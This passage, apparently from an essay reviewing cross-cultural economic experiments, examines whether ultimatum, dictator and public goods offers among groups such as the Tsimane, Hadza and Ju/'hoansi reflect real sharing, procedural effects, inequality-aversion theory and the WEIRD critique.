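| Number of people outside the family they spent time with | about 35 | no link | no link |
| Beer served to visitors | about 35 | no link | no link |
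| Beer drunk at other people's houses | about 35 | smaller | no link |

In Fátima, a larger Tsimane village, 73 people played the third-party punishment game. A week later, a visiting priest asked everyone to bring food for a feast. Members of ten of the 85 households helped, and adults from 34 households ate. Players who had given more in the game were no more likely to help with the feast.

Gurven and Winking made twenty comparisons between the games and daily behaviour, including some that used the smallest offer people would accept. Only two showed a link, about what chance would produce at their lenient threshold. They calculate that if the true correlation were a moderate 0.4, about thirteen would have shown one. That makes a strong connection unlikely, although the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same few players. Any single comparison proves little. With 18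 men, for example, the correlation of 0.14 between digging and ultimatum offers is compatible with a true value anywhere from about –0.35 to 0.57.

The everyday activities were hardly related to one another either. The only clear link among the fifteen pairs of activities was that men who dug more came from households that served more beer. Men who helped dig the well were not especially likely to share food. Whether a man helped may have depended on where he lived, since none of the 14 men who lived by the main river, about twenty minutes' walk away, did any digging. So people in Cosincho may have had no general generosity for the games to detect, which again suggests that people respond to particular situations.

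Hill and Gurven had already found something similar among the Aché. People who shared more food did not make larger ultimatum offers or contribute more to the common pot, even when contributions were public. The games could still reflect how the Aché share as a group, because players may all have followed the same sharing rule in the game while differing at home for other reasons, such as luck in hunting. But an Aché player's offer is a poor guide to how much that person shares.

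The connection is also weak outside remote villages. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a review by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, who found an average correlation of 0.14 between play in four common games and social behaviour outside them. This means that play in the games accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in that behaviour between people. In their own experiment, the correlation was 0.03.

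### What the Ju/'hoansi did with their winnings

In 2004 Polly Wiessner ran the dictator and ultimatum games with the Ju/'hoansi in three Namibian villages, then watched what people did with the money. Peaceful Societies, a website that reviews research on non-violent peoples, describes her 2009 article. The players divided $10, which they badly needed because they were hungry and their welfare payments were late. Wiessner promised that only she would know who gave what to whom. The players insisted on a minimum gift of $1, because otherwise it would not be a game about giving.

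The Ju/'hoansi gave little in the dictator game and even less in the ultimatum game, played straight afterwards, though fear of refusal should have raised their offers. Some people who had given $4 or $5 in the first game gave less in the second. Wiessner thinks that by then they had become convinced that nobody would find out what they gave. Because everyone played the games in the same order, the design can't show whether offers fell for this reason or because the games differed.

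Over the next few days, some players from one village went to town with their own winnings and other people's. They bought food, and the group shared the cooked meals equally, although people had contributed different amounts of money. They left out one faction that had not shared a goat's meat properly, and criticised it loudly while they ate. The next day the two sides fought, and the excluded faction moved away. According to Wiessner's abstract, reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, players "were stingy and did not punish" in the games, but were generous and did punish in daily life.

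The Ju/'hoansi are the clearest case of a game giving the wrong impression of how people live. An observer who had seen only their offers would have concluded that they do not share. In daily life they do share, among neighbours who know what each person has and can ask for some of it. The experiment's rules prevented both, so the offers may still be a good guide to what hungry people do with cash when nobody can ask for it or find out about it.

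### Telling players what the game is about

If players follow the rule of a familiar situation, naming a situation should change how they play. Students did contribute less to a common pot when experimenters called the game a "Wall Street game" than when they called it a "community game" with the same payoffs.

In a 2007 study of Samburu herders in Kenya, Carolyn Lesorogol compared the standard dictator game with a version in which players imagined sharing the meat of a slaughtered goat. They gave less in the meat version, where a local rule set the suitable share. The standard game therefore made the Samburu look more generous than their own rule for meat requires.

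Cronk (2007) ran a trust game with Maa speakers in another part of Kenya. In this game, the first player may send money to the second, the experimenter increases it, and the second decides how much to send back. Cronk told some players that this was an *osotua* game, after the Maa word for a bond between people who help each other in times of real need. These players sent less and expected less in return. The bond obliges people to ask only for what they need, so a small transfer did not necessarily mean a lack of trust.

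The Ik of Uganda became notorious in 1972, when Colin Turnbull, who had lived with them during a famine, described them as almost entirely selfish. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* reports dictator games played by 120 Ik adults between 2016 and 2018. In the standard version they gave about as much as people elsewhere, and they gave more when the experimenters mentioned Ik beliefs about sharing with people in need.

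These experiments are stronger evidence than the whaling parallel for the idea that players look for a rule, because the researchers chose the story before they saw the offers. They also make it harder to interpret the standard game, in which players supply their own stories and the experimenter does not know what they are.

People might follow different rules when they share money than when they share other things, as Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) point out in a study of Maasai herders. Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, tested this with 109 Tsimane and 85 Poles, who each divided money, food or everyday objects. People in both countries shared all three in much the same way. But the researchers had given them everything they divided, and people may share food they have hunted or grown quite differently.

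### Did differences in procedure cause the differences in offers?

Henrich and colleagues used different procedures at different sites in the first round, and the anthropologist Richard Sosis argued that this could explain why offers differed. Henrich's team published the procedure used at each site, so readers can check Sosis's explanation. The table averages the groups' mean offers under each procedure, leaving out groups where the procedure was mixed or unclear.

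| Procedure | Groups | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions gave the money "to the pair" | 9 | 38% |
| Instructions gave the money to the proposer | 5 | 40% |
| Fieldworker explained the game to a group first | 6 | 42% |
| Fieldworker explained it only to individuals | 8 | 38% |
| Players received a fee for turning up | 7 | 40% |
| Players received no fee | 8 | 38% |
| Fieldworker gathered everyone in one place | 9 | 42% |
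| Fieldworker saw players one by one or at home | 4 | 35% |

Wording and fees made almost no difference. Proposers offered slightly more, not less, when the instructions described the money as theirs.

Gathering people together to play is the most serious candidate for explaining the variation in offers, with a gap of about eight points. Henrich and colleagues reply that Sosis left out the UCLA students, who played individually and offered 48 percent. Including them cuts the gap to about five points. Henrich also ran the game both ways with the Machiguenga, gathered and individually, and found no difference. Four groups are too few to rule out a real effect, but even eight points could explain only a small part of the range from 25 to 57 percent.

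Only responders saw the invented low offers in Lamalera, among the Aché and in Mongolia, so those offers can't have changed what proposers offered. But they make refusals at those sites harder to compare with refusals elsewhere.

The best answer to Sosis is that groups sometimes played differently under the same procedure. Patton's randomly paired Quichua and Achuar players heard the same instructions, but the Quichua offered 25 percent and the Achuar 43. If offers varied as much within each group as they did among the Tsimane, the true gap is probably between 7 and 29 percentage points. In Chile, Mapuche farmers put 34 percent into a common pot and their non-Mapuche neighbours 58 percent under the same procedure, although only twelve people from each group played. But the Kazakhs and Torguuds of Mongolia made similar offers under identical procedures, and the Au and the Gnau also made offers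 similar to each other's.

Patton's result shows that a large gap between groups can appear even when the procedure is the same. It can't show that the Achuar are more generous, because the two groups may have understood the same words differently, including Patton's invitation to a communal work party. Henrich and colleagues accept that a procedure might matter in one place and not in another, and they regard this as itself a cultural difference. Their reply supports the claim that groups play differently, but it doesn't help determine which group is kinder.

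The second round used the same script at every site, and average offers still ranged from 25 to 51 percent. Henrich and colleagues call this the best evidence that differences in procedure did not cause the variation. They are probably right about offers, but refusals were less stable, as the Hadza results show.

### Small samples

The first round averaged 38 pairs per group, compared with 29 in the four-city student experiment of 1991. Henrich and colleagues use this comparison to defend their samples, but it shows only that student samples were small too. With ten pairs in each Mongolian group, the average offer is known only to within about ten points either way, so we should not read much into whether the Kazakhs rank above or below the Mapuche.

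### Did players understand, and did they believe the promise of secrecy?

Many players had little or no schooling, so strange offers might be mistakes. The fieldworkers usually tested players and left out those who could not follow the rules. Henrich also ranked the Mapuche players who passed the test on how well they understood the strategy and the sums, and neither ranking predicted their offers. Marlowe counted how many practice examples each Hadza player needed. The number did not predict men's offers, but women who needed fewer examples offered more. Women also offered more in large camps, so it is unclear whether understanding was the reason. Schooling did not predict offers among the Sangu, Orma, Mapuche, Au or Gnau.

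Confusion is therefore a poor explanation for most of the variation. But in a village where little stays secret for long, players can understand the rules and still not believe that their choices will stay private. Gurven reports that the fieldworkers broadly agreed that even players who said they understood the promise of secrecy seemed to play as if others might find out.

Gurven and two colleagues later compared secret and public dictator games in nine Tsimane villages and found little difference. Either the players did not care who knew, or they did not believe the secret games were really secret. Gifts differed between villages, and players were good at guessing the most common gift in their own village, which was also roughly what they considered fair. So even a game that reveals little about individuals may reflect a local idea of a proper gift.

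### A rich outsider in the room

The experimenter was usually a foreigner whom the players knew and who had far more money than they did. Players might have given more to impress him, or treated the game as a way to get money out of him. Henrich and colleagues checked whether offers depended on how long each fieldworker had lived at the site, which ranged from one to 75 months, and found no pattern. They also argue that wanting to impress a familiar visitor should raise offers, whereas most of the groups offered less than students do. This is a reasonable reply for the Machiguenga, but it doesn't address the concern that offers among the Aché and in Lamalera were too high.

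Henrich directly tested the effect of the experimenter's identity among the Mapuche, using a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. He and three local people, some Mapuche and some not, took turns running the game. Players cooperated about as often with Henrich in charge as with a Mapuche man, and less often with a local man who was not Mapuche. Neighbours may worry people more than a foreigner, who has no place in their local system of status and obligations.

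If players believed that the visitor would not know what they gave, the secret dictator games among the Orma and the Samburu also suggest that they were not giving mainly to please the visitor.

### Designing better games

In 2005 Michael Chibnik published a broad critique of economic experiments in anthropology. Gurven and Winking cite him for the view that the games are too contrived to reflect everyday behaviour, and Cronk cites him as one of several critics who thought the studies neglected culture and the way experimenters present the game. The later experiments with meat, osotua and Ik beliefs partly address that complaint.

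*Preferences and constraints* (2020) defends the games on other grounds. How people behave in daily life depends on what they want and on what limits them, such as poverty or the demands of relatives. A game that removes some of those limits can reveal a preference that daily life hides, so a mismatch between the two may be informative. A poor herder who gives nothing to his neighbours might share readily if he had something to spare. But this defence can excuse any mismatch, so it is testable only if researchers also measure the limits and predict in advance whose behaviour will differ from their play.

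Other researchers have dropped anonymity. In one experiment, Tsimane women knew whose plastic beads they were taking, although the victims could not learn who had taken them. The women took more beads from those they had quarrelled with over meat or men, but also more from friends and close relatives, and fewer from women they called enemies. Gurven and Winking value the result because nobody had predicted it and it led the anthropologists to go back and ask the women about their rivalries. They also want experimenters to have the same people play several games, on different days, before judging how generous anyone is.

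*Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016) describes games in which hunter-gatherers distributed resources openly, as they do in camp. These games did match the cooperation that researchers measured in daily life. The 2019 Hadza game changed a different feature by letting players take tokens as well as give them.

Games in which players know their partners probably describe daily sharing better than anonymous games do. But someone who gives to a named neighbour may be generous or may expect a favour next week, and researchers can't tell which from the game. The original experiments kept players anonymous to separate these motives. A researcher who wants to know both how people share and why would need to run both kinds of game with the same players and compare the results.

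## Is it irrational to refuse money or to offer more than necessary?

People often call it irrational to refuse money or to offer more than necessary. They may mean that someone fails to pursue her own aims consistently, or only that she ends up with less money than she could have had. A responder who turns down three coins out of ten is irrational in the second sense, but he may still be acting consistently if he would rather have nothing than see the proposer keep seven.

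Henrich and colleagues use "rational" to mean consistent, and they wrote in 2005 that their findings therefore have no bearing on whether people are rational. Toshio Yamagishi, commenting on the same findings, described students as less "rational" than people in societies without a modern market economy. Both sides agree that Machiguenga and Tsimane responders took nearly every offer and that students often did not.

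### Wanting more than money

People can fail a test of consistency. Someone who keeps eight coins out of ten when she could have split them evenly, and then chooses the even split when she could have kept eight, has reversed herself. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller ran dictator games in which each coin the dictator gave up could be worth more or less than one coin to the other player. Most people gave as though they had a stable ranking of outcomes and were responding to the price of giving, much as shoppers respond to prices.

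A refusal can easily be sensible if people care about more than money. Ainslie (2005), a psychiatrist, suggests that an angry responder may get more satisfaction from refusing than from the money. He also thinks a proposer may treat her offer as a test of whether she has overcome selfishness, and that telling her the game happens only once does not excuse her from the test. Both ideas are plausible, but if any satisfaction counts as a good reason, no refusal could be irrational. To explain anything, a theory must specify what people want precisely enough that their behaviour could prove it wrong.

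People can also misjudge the situation, whatever their preferences. The economist Daniel Zizzo pointed out that societies may differ in how their members reason about an unfamiliar problem as well as in what they value. Some of the Hadza proposers whose offers were rejected in 2002 may have misjudged what their neighbours would accept.

### A price on inequality

The best-known precise theory comes from two economists, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people care only about money while others also dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones behind. For two players, a person's satisfaction, or utility, is:

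utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between zero and one. They exclude a β of one because a person with that value would throw away a coin just to reduce her lead by a coin, and they consider this implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

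Suppose a proposer offers a responder two coins out of ten. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps eight and he is six coins behind. With an α of 1/3, that gap bothers him as much as losing two coins would, which exactly cancels the two he gains. With an α of 1, it bothers him as much as losing six, so accepting is worth minus four to him. Refusing is worth zero, because both players then get nothing, so a responder with an α of 1 does better by refusing.

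The general rule takes one more step. If the stake is 1 and the offer is *s*, less than half, the proposer ends up ahead by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to the responder, and he accepts if this is at least zero. Rearranging gives the smallest share he will accept:

*s* = α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 1/3 therefore accepts no less than 20 percent, and one with an α of 1 accepts no less than 33 percent. The minimum stays below half however large α becomes.

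The proposer's offer depends on β. Each coin she gives up costs her one coin but narrows her lead by two, and she values that reduction in inequality at 2β coins. If β is greater than 1/2, she gains more than she loses from each coin she gives, so she offers an even split. If β is less than 1/2, she would rather keep the money and gives only enough to limit the risk of refusal.

Fehr and Schmidt then proposed a mixture of people that would roughly reproduce how students play. For each type of responder, the last column of the table gives the average share of the stake that an entirely selfish proposer would earn by offering just enough to satisfy that type and everyone less demanding.

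| α | Proportion of people | Smallest share accepted | Selfish proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | almost nothing | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 56% |

Even a selfish proposer who knew these proportions would make the fairly generous offer of a third, because seven in ten responders dislike getting less than the proposer.

Fehr and Schmidt chose these values of α to fit ultimatum games, so the fit is only weak evidence for the theory. The game in which nine proposers compete for one responder provides stronger evidence. A proposer who hates inequality cannot prevent it, because if she holds back, somebody else wins with a higher offer. Since the outcome will be unequal anyway, she would rather be the winner. Fehr and Schmidt prove that at least two proposers will end up offering the whole stake, whatever the players' values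 of α and β, and this is what happened in all four countries. One theory can therefore explain why similar students divided money fairly evenly in pairs and very unevenly in a market.

The theory does worse elsewhere. It predicts that dictators give either half or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. They can repair this by assuming that each extra coin of advantage bothers people more than the one before. It is harder for them to explain why people refuse more than half the stake, as many Au, Gnau and Ghanaian responders did. If β is below one, a responder is better off accepting any offer above half, even the whole stake. The squared penalty that Barr and colleagues use allows such refusals.

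The impunity game, in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing, is another difficulty because nobody with these preferences would refuse. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick reported in 1995 that responders rarely did, but in later experiments about a third refused unfair offers. Some people may be protesting how the proposer treated them, whatever the final division. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but left them out of their model to keep the mathematics manageable.

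### Can α and β differ from one society to another?

The theory can't account for the cross-cultural results if it assumes the same mixture of people in every society. Fehr and Schmidt already suspected that the mixture varied between countries, since American and Slovenian students refused offers more often than Japanese and Israeli students. The obvious next step is to give each society its own mixture.

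The formula for the smallest acceptable share can also be solved for α. A responder whose minimum is *s* has an α of *s*/(1 − 2*s*). In the second round the average minimum was 7 percent among the Tsimane and 38 percent among the Gusii, which would correspond to α values of about 0.08 and 1.6. These figures are rough, because individuals may differ widely from their group's average. Still, a twentyfold difference in α would describe the contrast between people who accept almost any offer and people who insist on more than a third.

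No Tsimane dictator in the first round kept everything, but the theory requires β, the weight on being ahead, to be at least 1/2 before a dictator gives anything. A typical Tsimane would therefore have to mind being ahead at least six times as much as being behind, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Making the penalty grow with the size of the lead does not help, because the dictator must still find it worthwhile to give the first coin. It seems more natural to suppose that the dictators were following an idea of a proper gift, and that the responders did not think of any offer as too small to accept.

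In a review essay on the first-round book, *Foundations of Human Sociality*, Samuelson (2005) welcomes social preferences but wants data to constrain what otherwise looks like "a game with no rules". That worry is especially relevant here, because choosing one number to match a society's offers and another to match its refusals describes the society without explaining it.

Separate values of α and β for each society would be more useful if they also predicted something new. As Fehr and Schmidt proposed, a researcher could test this by estimating the values from one game and then predicting how the same people play another. The competition among nine proposers would be a hard test, because the theory predicts that the Gusii and the Tsimane, who played the ultimatum game so differently, would both offer the responder the entire stake. If they did, one set of principles would explain the behaviour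 of two very different peoples. Otherwise, changing α and β could not reconcile the theory with the result, since it makes the same prediction for all their values.

Samuelson also distinguishes preferences about who ends up with what from preferences about how the division came about, and thinks the first-round book should have worked out an example of the second kind. The distinction matters for New Guinea, where a responder may not mind having seven coins but object to receiving them as a large gift.

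### People learn what to want

Even perfect data would not explain why the Gusii care about low offers and the Tsimane do not. Henrich and colleagues argue that people grow up learning preferences that suit their local institutions. Children and adults copy others, especially successful ones. Once most people follow a norm, punishment can keep it in place, whether the norm is helpful or harmful. Different groups may therefore settle into different, equally stable ways of behaving.

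Henrich and colleagues add that groups with more cooperative norms tend to grow at the expense of others, including by winning wars. In *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation*, Price (2008) reviews two books from the same network of researchers and sees them as largely reflecting renewed interest in group selection, the idea that traits spread because the groups that have them outdo other groups. Someone could accept that people learn norms but reject this account of their origin. The games do not provide evidence for group selection, and Henrich and colleagues say they did not design them to decide between evolutionary theories.

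Research on children gives the learning theory some support. American children who played the ultimatum game for money began making fair offers before they began refusing unfair ones, and neither behavior reached adult levels until about age 22. But Margery Lucas and Laura Wagner cite experiments in which four-year-olds dividing stickers shared much as American adults do. They also note that children who had watched a stingy adult still gave more than the adult had. Children may start with some willingness to share and learn from others how much to share, and with whom.

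A learning theory should also predict which preferences people will learn. Samuelson writes that he could not have guessed beforehand whether markets would make people fairer or teach them to bargain harder. The researchers did expect higher offers in market societies, but a similar theory could have explained the opposite result.

The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith thought Henrich and colleagues contradicted themselves. They argue that players bring habits from daily life into the game, yet they deny that players bring their concern for reputation, on the grounds that the game is anonymous. Smith asked why players would bring one and not the other. His best evidence came from the Hadza, whose most common offer was 50 percent in large camps and 20 percent in small ones, although households in small camps share more food. This pattern is odd if offers reflect how generously people share,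 but it makes more sense if people in large camps worry more about what others will think of them or do to them.

Henrich and colleagues reply by separating preferences from beliefs. People form their preferences over years and cannot drop them when they start a game, but they can change their beliefs within minutes, and so can understand that nobody will find out what they offer. This removes the contradiction only if players believed the promise of secrecy. Henrich and colleagues find it plausible that many or most did, but Smith points out that several of the fieldworkers had themselves explained their results by players' concern for reputation.

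The Achuar of Ecuador made much larger offers than the Quichua, which John Patton attributed to the greater stability of the Achuar coalition in village politics. Smith also reported that the Quichua coalition later became the more stable one and the Quichua became the more generous players. This is weak evidence, because Smith heard it from Patton and gives no figures. If it is right, offers can change with local politics within a few years. Changed expectations about neighbours would explain that more easily than preferences learnt in childhood.

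### Habits that experience may change

The game theorist Ken Binmore complained that Henrich and colleagues were attacking a straw man. In his view, economic theory requires only that people choose consistently, and how far they pursue income is a question for experiments. He added that nobody, as far as he knew, expects inexperienced players to maximise their income. Like Zamir, he argued that selfishness alone does not imply tiny offers, because any division can be a Nash equilibrium.

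Henrich and colleagues answered that economists may not need the assumption of selfishness but constantly make it, usually without comment. They quoted the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who held that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Binmore is right that the theory doesn't require this assumption, and Henrich and colleagues are right that textbooks make it anyway. Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban objected that experiments had already refuted the assumption many times since the 1960s. But those experiments mostly involved students, and the behaviour of the Machiguenga and Tsimane responders suggests that the assumption was worth testing elsewhere.

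Binmore thinks that people begin an unfamiliar game with whatever norm its description brings to mind, such as the Orma *harambee*. In his view, that norm survives in daily life because people deal with each other repeatedly and enforce it, but players in the laboratory adjust as they gain experience. He reports that in public goods games with new partners each round, about 90 percent of players contribute nothing after ten rounds or so.

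People do not drift towards selfish play in the same way in the ultimatum game. Binmore explained why in a 1995 model he built with John Gale and Larry Samuelson. Suppose most responders refuse three coins out of ten. A proposer who offers three loses seven coins whenever a responder refuses, so she soon learns to offer more. A responder who refuses three coins loses them only when he gets such an offer. If one proposer in a hundred still offers three, refusing costs him an average of 0.03 coins a game, so he has almost no reason to change. Proposers therefore learn to offer more before responders learn to accept less, and play can stay near an even split for a very long time even if everyone cares only about money.

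On this account, a refusal is a mistake that costs too little to be worth correcting. The account could also explain why societies differ, since learning can leave groups that begin with different norms near different equilibria.

Henrich and colleagues doubt that the decline in contributions in public goods games shows people learning to be selfish. Players who cooperate only as long as others do can punish free riders only by contributing less themselves. When Andreoni reshuffled the groups and restarted the game, average contributions jumped back to about half of the maximum before falling again, although players had surely not forgotten how the payoffs worked. This is a good reply about public goods games, but it does not refute Binmore's account of the ultimatum game, because he and his critics both expect refusals to persist there.

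The Tsimane would be a better test. Their responders accept nearly everything, so purely selfish proposers who played many times with new partners would learn that small offers are safe, and their offers should fall towards the minimum. If proposers care about the other player, or about giving a proper share, their offers should level off at roughly what they give as dictators. First-round players could not learn this way because each played the ultimatum game only once.

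Samuelson raises a related doubt about the Orma. A *harambee* is part of a long relationship among neighbours, but the experiment happened once. If the players behaved as they do in a *harambee*, their contributions may reveal little about their preferences. Binmore and Henrich agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both think people start from a local norm. They disagree about whether the norm has changed what people want or only how they behave until they learn from experience to act differently.

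### Minds that expect to be found out

Burnham and Kurzban compare players with herring gulls, which choose badly when researchers give them artificial eggs. The gulls' way of choosing evolved with real eggs and works well when the eggs are real. If Tooby is right that people in ancestral groups all knew one another, human generosity and anger may likewise lead to bad choices when an experimenter arranges a single anonymous meeting.

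In support, they cite experiments in which people gave more when shown images of eyes. One raised contributions to a common pot by 29 percent, and another increased dictator gifts by 32 percent. Henrich and colleagues calculated that the eyes in the dictator game added 83 cents to gifts from a $10 stake, about as much as other small changes in presentation. The evidence weakened further in 2017, when two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found no overall increase in generosity from pictures of eyes.

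Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the argument a more exact form in 2011. They simulated a population whose members could never be sure whether they would meet a partner again, and let the more successful strategies spread. Someone who mistakes a single meeting for the start of a relationship wastes only one act of kindness, while someone who mistakes a relationship for a single meeting loses all its later benefits. If a wasted kind act loses one coin and a lasting partnership gains ten overall, kindness is the better choice on average whenever the chance of meeting again is greater than one in eleven. Natural selection could therefore favour people who are generous even when they think they will probably never see the other person again.

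Matthew Zefferman objected in 2014 that this model treats cooperation as the best strategy whenever people meet repeatedly, although repeated games have many equilibria, including uncooperative ones. A mind that learns the local norm would do better than one that always starts out generous, which is closer to Henrich's view.

Henrich and colleagues had already raised several objections in 2005 to the general idea that people's minds treat a single game as if it will be repeated. They argued that because people play differently in single and repeated games, the theory has to assume that their minds notice the difference but cannot reduce their estimate of the chance of being found out to zero. Chimpanzees also return favours within small groups, yet in experiments with single choices they show no concern for what another chimpanzee gets. And if everyone's mind assumes that the game will be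 repeated, everyone should refuse low offers, since holding out for more is worthwhile in a repeated game.

People in Tsimane and Machiguenga villages deal mostly with people they will meet again, but their responders accepted almost any offer, which fits the evolutionary theory poorly. The Hadza, who live by foraging and often refused offers, fit it better. The theory can also allow for local differences. Christophe Heintz proposed that people learn rules of thumb for investing in their reputation, and that these rules depend on the kinds of agreement common where they live. A Tsimane who rarely makes such agreements outside the family would have little use for a rule about refusing bad ones. Heintz's version fits the variation, but it relies so heavily on learning that it becomes hard to distinguish from the theory that people learn preferences.

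Someone whose habits serve him well over a lifetime can lose money in an unusual experiment without being foolish. If the evolutionary account is right, refusing an offer is a poor choice within the game, but it follows from a good general policy. The responder may feel only anger and not think about his reputation.

### Staying ahead of rivals

Marlowe defended the Hadza refusals by arguing that evolution favors people who do better than their rivals, and that accepting one coin puts the proposer eight coins ahead. This argument works only if a man has few rivals. If he accepts the coin, he gains one and the proposer gains nine. If the proposer is one of his N rivals, they gain an average of 9/N coins each, so accepting improves his position relative to the average rival once he has more than nine rivals. Marlowe's camps averaged 29 people, so his argument requires men to compete within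 a much smaller group, such as men of similar age who are looking for wives.

A responder playing purely to beat the proposer should refuse every offer below half. Hadza responders in 1998 accepted 12 of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less, so most of them cannot have been playing that way. A milder concern about getting less than the proposer fits better. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, where α is the weight a player puts on being behind, refusing one coin out of ten takes an α of only a little more than 1/8. Marlowe can still make a separate argument about reputation, that people who get angry over a bad share get better shares outside the game.

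### Strange subjects or strange experiments?

In 2010 Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan drew a much wider conclusion from cross-cultural research in *The Weirdest People in the World?* They reported that 96 percent of the subjects in a sample of leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12 percent of the world's population. They argued that these WEIRD subjects are often outliers, and so among the worst people to study to learn about humans in general. For example, when shown two equal lines with arrowheads, American students saw one as about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw almost no difference. The economic games were another of their examples.

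The games support the warning about relying on students, but they do not show that WEIRD people are all alike or always extreme. Barr and colleagues rank the fifteen second-round populations by average gift in the dictator game. Adults in rural Missouri are at the top, level with the fishing villages of Sanquianga in Colombia. Students at Emory University in Atlanta are third from the bottom, just above the Hadza and the Tsimane. The two American groups are almost as far apart as any two populations in the study.

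Students in different countries can also play very differently once a game allows punishment. Simon Gächter, Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni ran a public goods game in four cities, first without punishment and then with it. The table shows average contributions over ten rounds.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 8.5 | 16.2 | 90% |
| Strasbourg | 8.0 | 11.3 | 41% |
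| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Samara | 10.4 | 11.5 | 11% |

Students in Minsk and Samara punished free riders about as hard as students in Zurich did, but they punished people who had contributed their share roughly four times as hard as the Zurich students did. Much of the punishment of contributors seems to have been revenge by free riders who expected to be punished. The groups had behaved similarly when punishment was not possible.

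Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber agreed in 2010 that psychologists study too narrow a range of people, but added that the experiments are peculiar as well. A stranger gives players money that nobody has earned and asks them to divide it with somebody they cannot identify. People in different places may interpret this situation differently, and so offer different amounts, even if their ideas of fairness do not differ deeply.

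How players interpret the game can greatly affect what they offer, even within one country. Vernon Smith and his colleagues changed only how American students were given the role of proposer and how the instructions described the game. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 28 percent, about the Machiguenga average, to 44 percent, the Shona average. In 2002 Todd Cherry and two colleagues had dictators earn the stake instead of being given it, and the proportion who gave nothing rose from 19 to 79 percent. When the experimenter also could not know what each dictator gave, the proportion reached 97 percent. If Americans' behavior can change this much depending on how they got the money, a Machiguenga who thinks of the stake as his own need not have an unusual sense of fairness.

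This is also a problem for an argument by Edouard Machery, Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, who took the first-round results as a clear case of moral disagreement that no further facts could settle. They reasoned that the games are simple and that the experimenters told everyone the same facts, so players who divided the money differently must have had different ideas of fairness. But the rules do not specify whose money it is, or whether an offer is a gift, a wage or a contribution. Players who answer those questions differently might divide the money differently even if they share the same idea of fairness.

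Baumard and Sperber's reply leaves open why players in different societies would understand the game differently. In the second round the fieldworkers used one script everywhere, so if the Gusii and the Tsimane understood it differently, the difference must come from what the players brought to the game. Researchers could test how much these differences in understanding matter by telling players beforehand who owns the money and why, then measuring how much of the variation between societies remained.

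In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, altruism and willingness to punish unfair treatment varied more within countries than between them. This fits the wide variation in offers within each first-round society. In his 2020 book, *The WEIRDest People in the World*, Henrich instead looks for historical causes of differences between populations. He argues that the medieval Church's ban on marriage between cousins broke up large kin groups in western Europe and gradually made people there more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. In 2021 the psychologist Sakshi Ghai proposed retiring the division between WEIRD people and everyone else, because it puts most of humanity under a single label.

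Psychologists have been slow to act on the original complaint. When Amber Thalmayer, Cecilia Toscanelli and Jeffrey Arnett repeated the count in 2021, they found a smaller share of American samples, but mainly because other rich Western countries had supplied more. Studies outside these countries have also begun to adapt the experiment to the people taking part. In the Hadza game published in February 2026, for example, players could take tokens from a campmate.
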